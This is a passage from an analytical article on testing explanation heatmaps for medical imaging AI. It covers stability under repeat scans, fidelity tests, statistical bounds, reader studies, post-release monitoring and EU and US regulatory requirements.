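Lago and colleagues propose testing explanations for consistency (their word for stability), plausibility, fidelity and usefulness, in that order. The first three tests need only stored data, so developers can discard bad methods before taking up doctors' time. They also propose a reporting card that lists the explanation method, the intended user and task, the known limitations, the cases where the method fails, and the test results.

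As a demonstration, Lago and colleagues tested two heatmap methods on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained one lesion. Because software had generated the images, they knew exactly where each lesion was. They trained a detection network on images of fatty breasts with lesions 7 mm in radius, then tested it on lesions 5 mm in radius so that it would make some mistakes.

The heatmap method Eigen CAM finds the main pattern in the network's internal grids, while the other method, Ablation CAM, removes parts of the network one at a time and measures how much the output changes. The researchers varied the simulated X-ray dose and rotated the images, then rotated the heatmaps back before comparing them. The model's accuracy stayed stable, but the similarity between heatmaps varied notably, whether measured by SSIM, IoU or squared differences. One of the illustrated rotations is 50 degrees,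 far more than a technologist would normally accept in a mammogram, so the dose results are more relevant to hospitals.

Ablation CAM's heatmaps matched the lesions significantly better than Eigen CAM's. They also did better on fidelity, since hiding the region that Ablation CAM marked most strongly made the model less accurate, while hiding Eigen CAM's region made little difference. This is good evidence that the model was using the regions that Ablation CAM marked.

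One example from Lago and colleagues is less convincing. Hiding the hottest region left the prediction unchanged but greatly changed the heatmap, which they interpret as a sign of higher fidelity. But if the prediction didn't change, the model may not have needed that region, so the heatmap could have highlighted the wrong one.

The order of the tests is also debatable. A faithful heatmap of a model that relies on chest tubes would fail the plausibility test, and a developer who stopped there would discard a correct warning that the model needs retraining. *Towards an Evaluation Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Amengual-Alcover, Jaume-i-Capó and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking the algorithm before measuring users' trust, because trust in an unfaithful explanation is irrelevant. Testing fidelity before plausibility would similarly keep developers from rejecting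 an explanation because it accurately shows a model's flaws.

The framework comes from a research paper by FDA employees and is not an FDA requirement. Lago and colleagues hope it will "spark a dialogue". They set no pass marks and say developers must justify their own for each application. They also didn't test usefulness, which requires medical professionals.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

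A developer can't set a pass mark without knowing what the explanation is for. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, a 2026 editorial, recommends that researchers specify the user, the task and the decision that the explanation should support. They could then define a failure in terms of that decision:

- If a heatmap helps to aim a biopsy, a failure could be a hottest point that moves by more than 1 cm.
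- If a heatmap tells a radiologist where to look first, a failure could be a move to a different lung zone.
- If a ranked list appears in intensive care, a failure could be a new factor at the top.

Developers should choose the definition before they see any results. Otherwise they could pick whichever measure favours their product, as a developer could have done with the eight heatmap methods on ResNet50. They should also decide in advance everything that affects what the clinician sees, including the explanation method, its baseline, the number of random samples and the cut-off for colouring a region.

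Showing that an explanation is stable and faithful doesn't justify every use of it. *To explain or not to explain?* (2022) warns that clinicians might assume that the factors in an explanation cause the disease, but even a perfectly stable and faithful explanation only describes the model.

### Collecting realistic pairs of scans

The most realistic way to test the stability of explanations is to scan the same patient twice within a few minutes. The two scans differ in position, breathing, exposure and sensor noise by the amounts that occur in a real clinic. Repeating the imaging is easy with skin photographs and ultrasound. For models that use patient records, a nurse could repeat the measurements.

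A second X-ray or CT scan would expose the patient to extra radiation, so researchers could use repeat scans that already exist. But staff often repeat a scan because the first one was poor, so these pairs may overstate ordinary variation. Where there are too few pairs, researchers could measure how much the scans in each pair differ in contrast, sharpness and noise, then add similar variation to other patients' full-size images.

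The software has to align each pair of scans before comparing their heatmaps. If a patient moves 2 cm to the left between scans, a correct heatmap also moves 2 cm. Without alignment, the test would count this shift as a failure.

The researchers should then set aside the pairs whose prediction changed. Elangovan and Ting kept only X-rays that their networks had classified correctly, but a test for clinical use should also include wrong diagnoses that stayed the same, because clinicians will see explanations for those too. The model's output can change a lot without changing the diagnosis. If the cut-off for pneumonia is 50%, a fall from 95% to 55% leaves the diagnosis the same but could easily justify a different heatmap. Researchers could therefore keep only pairs whose scores differ by less than, say, 5 percentage points, and report the others separately.

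### Comparing with a rerun and another patient

A similarity score is hard to interpret without two other measurements. One is the similarity between two runs of the explanation method on the same file, $s_{\text{rerun}}$. The other is the similarity between heatmaps of two different patients, $s_{\text{other}}$, who should have the same diagnosis and the same type of scan. If $s_{\text{pair}}$ is the similarity between heatmaps of one patient's two scans, a simple way to combine the three is

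$$R=\frac{s_{\text{pair}}-s_{\text{other}}}{s_{\text{rerun}}-s_{\text{other}}}$$

$R$ is 1 if rescanning the patient changes the heatmap no more than a rerun does, and 0 if the heatmaps from the two scans differ as much as those of two different patients. Suppose Grad-CAM heatmaps have a similarity of 0.60 between scans of the same patient, 1 between reruns and 0.30 between patients. $R$ is then (0.60 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30), or about 0.43, so rescanning has removed more than half of the similarity that was specific to the patient.

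Now suppose SmoothGrad scores 0.61 between scans, 0.62 between reruns and 0.30 between patients. $R$ is 0.31/0.32, or about 0.97. Rescanning added almost nothing to the variation, but the method gives quite different heatmaps each time it is run on the same file, so developers need to report the rerun score as well as $R$. Averaging over more noisy copies would reduce the variation between reruns. Fixing the random numbers would make the reruns identical, but this would only hide the problem, since other random numbers would have produced a different heatmap.

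Stability depends on the explanation method as well as the model, so the developer must test the method that the product displays. If its explanations prove unstable, a second method can help find the cause. If explanations from two very different methods both shift to the same new place, the model has probably switched to different evidence. If only one shifts, the method that produced it is the more likely cause.

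Elangovan and Ting want research papers on stability to report at least two methods with different mathematical foundations. They also propose penalising networks whose stability score varies between methods, measured by

$$\sigma^2_{\text{method}}(M)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\big(S_{M,a}-\bar S_M\big)^2$$

where $S_{M,a}$ is the stability of model $M$ with method $a$, $A$ is the set of methods, and $\bar S_M$ is the model's average. This variance alone would be a poor guide. On their own chest X-rays, it is about 0.0045 for InceptionV3 and 0.0046 for ResNet50V2, although ResNet50V2 was much less stable with both methods. A network that was equally unstable with every method would have a perfect score of 0.

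### Insertion and deletion tests

Fidelity tests check whether the model uses the pixels that the heatmap marks. In a deletion test, software removes pixels in order, starting with those scored highest in the heatmap, and records the model's output after each step. If the heatmap is faithful, the output should fall quickly. An insertion test starts with a blank or blurred image and adds pixels in the same order, so the output should rise quickly. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced this pair of tests in 2018. Each test's score is the area under the curve of outputs, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

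Suppose again that a model outputs the larger of two signs, one in each lung. The table shows the areas for two patients when the heatmap ranks the right lung first and when it ranks the left first.

| Signs (right, left) | Lung ranked first | Deletion area | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0 | Right | 0.225 | 0.675 |
| 0.90, 0 | Left | 0.675 | 0.225 |
| 0.50, 0.49 | Right | 0.370 | 0.375 |
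| 0.50, 0.49 | Left | 0.375 | 0.370 |

For the patient with disease only in the right lung, the heatmap that ranks the right lung first scores clearly better on both tests. For the patient with disease in both lungs, the two heatmaps score almost the same, which is correct because neither lung matters much more than the other. But this means a heatmap showing only one lung can get the best possible score on these tests and still mislead a doctor.

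An area is hard to interpret on its own, so researchers should compare it with the area for a random ordering of the pixels. The result may also depend on what replaces the deleted pixels, so researchers should repeat the test with blurred tissue and with realistic generated tissue.

Amengual-Alcover and colleagues note that critics have found fidelity measures of this kind unreliable. They also describe artificial datasets for which researchers know the correct explanation. For example, a developer could add a small marker to every X-ray with pneumonia, train a copy of the model on these images, and then remove the marker to confirm that the copy relies on it. If it does, a heatmap that misses the marker is wrong. An explanation method that passes this test may still fail on real disease, because a marker is much easier to locate than a faint shadow.

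These fidelity tests are most useful when researchers run them on both scans in a pair. Suppose the heatmap moves from the right lung to the left. If each heatmap does much better than a random ordering on its own scan, the model has probably switched to different evidence, and both explanations may be right. If the second heatmap does no better than random, noise has probably made the explanation inaccurate. A similarity score can't distinguish these cases, but a developer would need to make the model more stable in the first and change the explanation method in the second.

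### What 300 pairs can show

Suppose a developer collects 300 pairs of scans from 300 different patients, and the explanation doesn't fail for any of them. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^{300}$. The upper 95% bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx0.0099$$

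So the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. When no pair fails, this upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of pairs. With one failure in 300, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

Whether 1% is low enough depends on the decision. A hospital with 50,000 scans a year could have up to 500 misleading heatmaps. That may be tolerable if radiologists use them only as a reminder to look twice, but not if the heatmaps guide biopsies. To bring the bound down to 0.1%, the developer would need to test about 3,000 pairs without a failure.

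The calculation applies only to the pairs that remain after filtering. If the prediction changes in 10% of pairs, the developer has to collect about 334 to keep 300. The calculation also assumes that the pairs are independent, but pairs from the same patient aren't. If the 300 pairs consist of three from each of 100 patients, and the correlation between a patient's results is 0.5, the usual correction divides the sample by 1 + (3 − 1) × 0.5. That leaves the equivalent of 150 independent pairs and a bound of about 2%.

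Testing three hundred patients on one machine provides little evidence of how the explanation behaves on another manufacturer's machine. The developer should repeat the test at several outside hospitals and report each one separately, because a good average could hide one hospital where the explanation often fails. Radiologists at each hospital should also outline the disease in a sample of scans to check the heatmaps against, because comparing pairs of scans from the same machine can't reveal a heatmap that is wrong in the same way both times.

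### A reader study with wrong explanations

An explanation that passes these tests may still lead clinicians to worse decisions. The 2026 editorial recommends comparing people's performance with and without explanations while keeping the AI's predictions the same. It lists outcomes to measure, including whether people detect errors, whether they accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice, how long they take and how hard they have to work.

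Lago and colleagues would also count faster decisions as evidence of usefulness. That is risky because people may decide faster by checking less. A time saving should count only if accuracy and error detection don't get worse.

A study of a heatmap for locating disease would need at least four groups of cases: no AI, the prediction alone, the prediction with a good heatmap, and the prediction with a wrong heatmap. The wrong heatmaps should be real failures from the stability test, because an artificial heatmap in the corner of the image might be too easy to spot. The study should include both right and wrong predictions, and it should use past scans so that no patient's treatment depends on a heatmap the researchers know is wrong.

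Researchers could then combine the results with the failure rate. Suppose a good heatmap helps clinicians locate the disease in 3 more cases out of 100 than the prediction alone, and a wrong heatmap makes them miss it in 12 more. If $w$ is the share of heatmaps that are wrong, the average benefit in percentage points is

$$3(1-w)-12w=3-15w$$

The benefit falls to zero when $w$ is 20%. With a failure rate of 1%, it is 2.85 points. These numbers are invented, but the calculation shows why neither a stability test nor a reader study is enough on its own. The calculation assumes that missing a location does as much harm as finding one does good, which a surgeon might reasonably dispute.

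The study would need thousands of cases unless wrong heatmaps were much more common in it than in practice. But participants who notice many errors may check every heatmap more carefully than they would at work. Researchers could reduce this problem by showing each participant only a few wrong heatmaps and recruiting more participants.

### Monitoring after release

Software updates, new scanners and different patients can make an earlier test out of date. Ghassemi gave the example of a new disease or pandemic, when a model may start making wrong predictions because nobody has updated it quickly enough. Its explanations could fail in the same way.

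A hospital should save the heatmap the clinician saw, the exact image the model analysed, and the versions of the model and the explanation method. After each update, it could run the new software on a fixed set of past scans and count how many heatmaps fail under the original definition of failure.

The software could also run tests on current patients' scans. Each day, it could choose 20 scans at random, make a slightly altered copy of each, and compare the heatmaps. That would give 300 comparisons in 15 days without any work for clinicians. But if a new scanner shifted every heatmap in the same direction, the heatmaps for the original and the copy would still agree, so the hospital would also need radiologists to check a small sample of heatmaps against the scans every few months.

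### Safeguards on the screen

Clinicians also need a way to recognise when the explanation for a particular patient is doubtful. One option is to withhold the explanation when the image is poor. The developer could use the stability test to find the level of blur or noise at which failures become too common, and replace the heatmap with a short message above that level. But doctors may most want an explanation when a scan is hard to read. The reduced-contrast results for ConvNeXt also suggest that an image can look fine and still have an unstable heatmap.

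A more direct check would be to make several slightly altered copies of each image and show the heatmap only if the copies' heatmaps agree. This would take more computing time, but it would test the explanation itself instead of relying on image quality. It wouldn't catch errors that appear in all the heatmaps.

Another option is to flag predictions with low confidence. This requires calibrated confidence, meaning that predictions with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) points out that many deep-learning models are poorly calibrated. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues note that little research has compared how people respond to well-calibrated and poorly calibrated confidence.

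Even perfect calibration would apply only to the diagnosis, so a low-confidence flag would miss cases where noise changes the explanation but not the diagnosis.

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) recommends showing clinicians how accurate the AI was on similar past cases. The recommendation is based on an experiment with 272 participants, in which this information improved decisions but the AI's overall accuracy did not. Accuracy on similar cases was especially useful when the AI was confident but wrong.

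*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. The experiment didn't involve clinicians or medical decisions. Members of the public looked at facts such as a person's age, education and working hours, and judged whether that person earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was right in 32 of 40 cases. To find similar cases, the researchers trained a second model to predict where the first would make mistakes. The second model sorted the people being judged into groups, and the screen showed how often the AI had been right for each person's group.

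| What participants saw | Average share correct |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and its confidence | 82.5% |
| Prediction and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

Accuracy on similar cases helped, but ordinary confidence scores helped at least as much. Anyone who always copied the AI would have scored 80%, so the best two groups gained only a little from using their own judgement.

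The claim about confident errors doesn't fit these results well. The researchers chose the AI's eight errors so that the displayed figure, either the AI's confidence or its accuracy on similar cases, was suitably low for four and misleadingly high for the other four. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, both groups followed the wrong advice less often when the figure was low and more often when it was high. When it was high, people who saw accuracy followed the advice slightly less often than those who saw confidence, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

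The experiment also can't show what happens when confidence is high but accuracy on similar cases is low, or the reverse, because it included only cases in which both were above 80% or both were below it. Participants learned after every decision whether they had been right, whereas doctors often don't find out until much later, if at all.

A hospital could still adapt the idea to explanations. The screen could show how often radiologists judged that the model's heatmaps had covered the disease in similar scans, instead of showing the model's past accuracy. This figure would be imprecise if there were few similar scans. If the heatmaps had covered the disease in 31 of 40, the true rate could plausibly be from about 62% to 89%. The developer would also have to decide which scans count as similar. For heatmaps, the size of the abnormality and the quality of the image probably matter more than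 the patient's age.

Among these safeguards, only comparing heatmaps from altered copies directly checks whether ordinary noise would change the current patient's explanation. Confidence and past accuracy could be shown beside it, but each would need its own reader study, because in the income experiment a misleading figure made people more likely to follow a wrong prediction.

### What EU and US rules require

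Three articles of the EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, are directly relevant to explanations. Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe, where applicable, any features that help explain the system's output. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who are able to interpret the output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and decide not to follow the system.

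Under the Act, AI in a medical device is high-risk if EU law requires an independent body to assess the device, as it does for most software that helps to diagnose disease. A low-risk wellness app may not qualify, so Amengual-Alcover and colleagues are a little too broad in describing AI systems in healthcare as high-risk.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in some decisions that significantly affect them, and of the main elements of those decisions. The right covers only uses listed in Annex III, such as prioritising emergency patients. A model that reads chest X-rays doesn't fall under Article 86 merely by being a medical device. Even where the right applies, a hospital wouldn't necessarily satisfy it with a heatmap, because the explanation must address the decision about the patient.

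The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date, a year after the original, applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, including medical devices.

None of the three articles requires developers to test whether an explanation stays the same under ordinary noise. Article 15 does require high-risk systems to be accurate and robust. A regulator could argue that this requirement covers the explanation, since it is part of what the system displays, but the article doesn't mention explanations.

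Elangovan and Ting write that 2025 guidance from the US FDA requires explainability in proportion to clinical risk. But the document they cite is about plans for modifying an AI device after authorisation, and FDA guidance generally doesn't bind manufacturers. A manufacturer that expects to change its heatmap method could still use such a plan to describe the change in advance, along with the tests the new method must pass.

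The FDA and its counterparts in Canada and the UK also published ten principles for medical machine learning in 2021. One is that developers should focus on how well the person and the AI perform together, and consider whether people can interpret the model's output. This supports reader studies in general, but doesn't specify a study in which readers are shown wrong explanations.

Explanations can also affect whether US law treats software as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises health professionals if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely mainly on the software. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify, but the developer of a program that works from patient records might present a ranked list of factors as the basis for its recommendations. If the list were unstable or unfaithful, the clinician would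 be reviewing the wrong reasons, and the FDA might never have assessed the program.

The FDA doesn't appear to require stability tests for explanations. Lago and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no comprehensive framework for evaluating explanations was available. Meanwhile, hospitals can ask a supplier for a completed reporting card, including the number of scan pairs tested and the number of failures, before buying its product.
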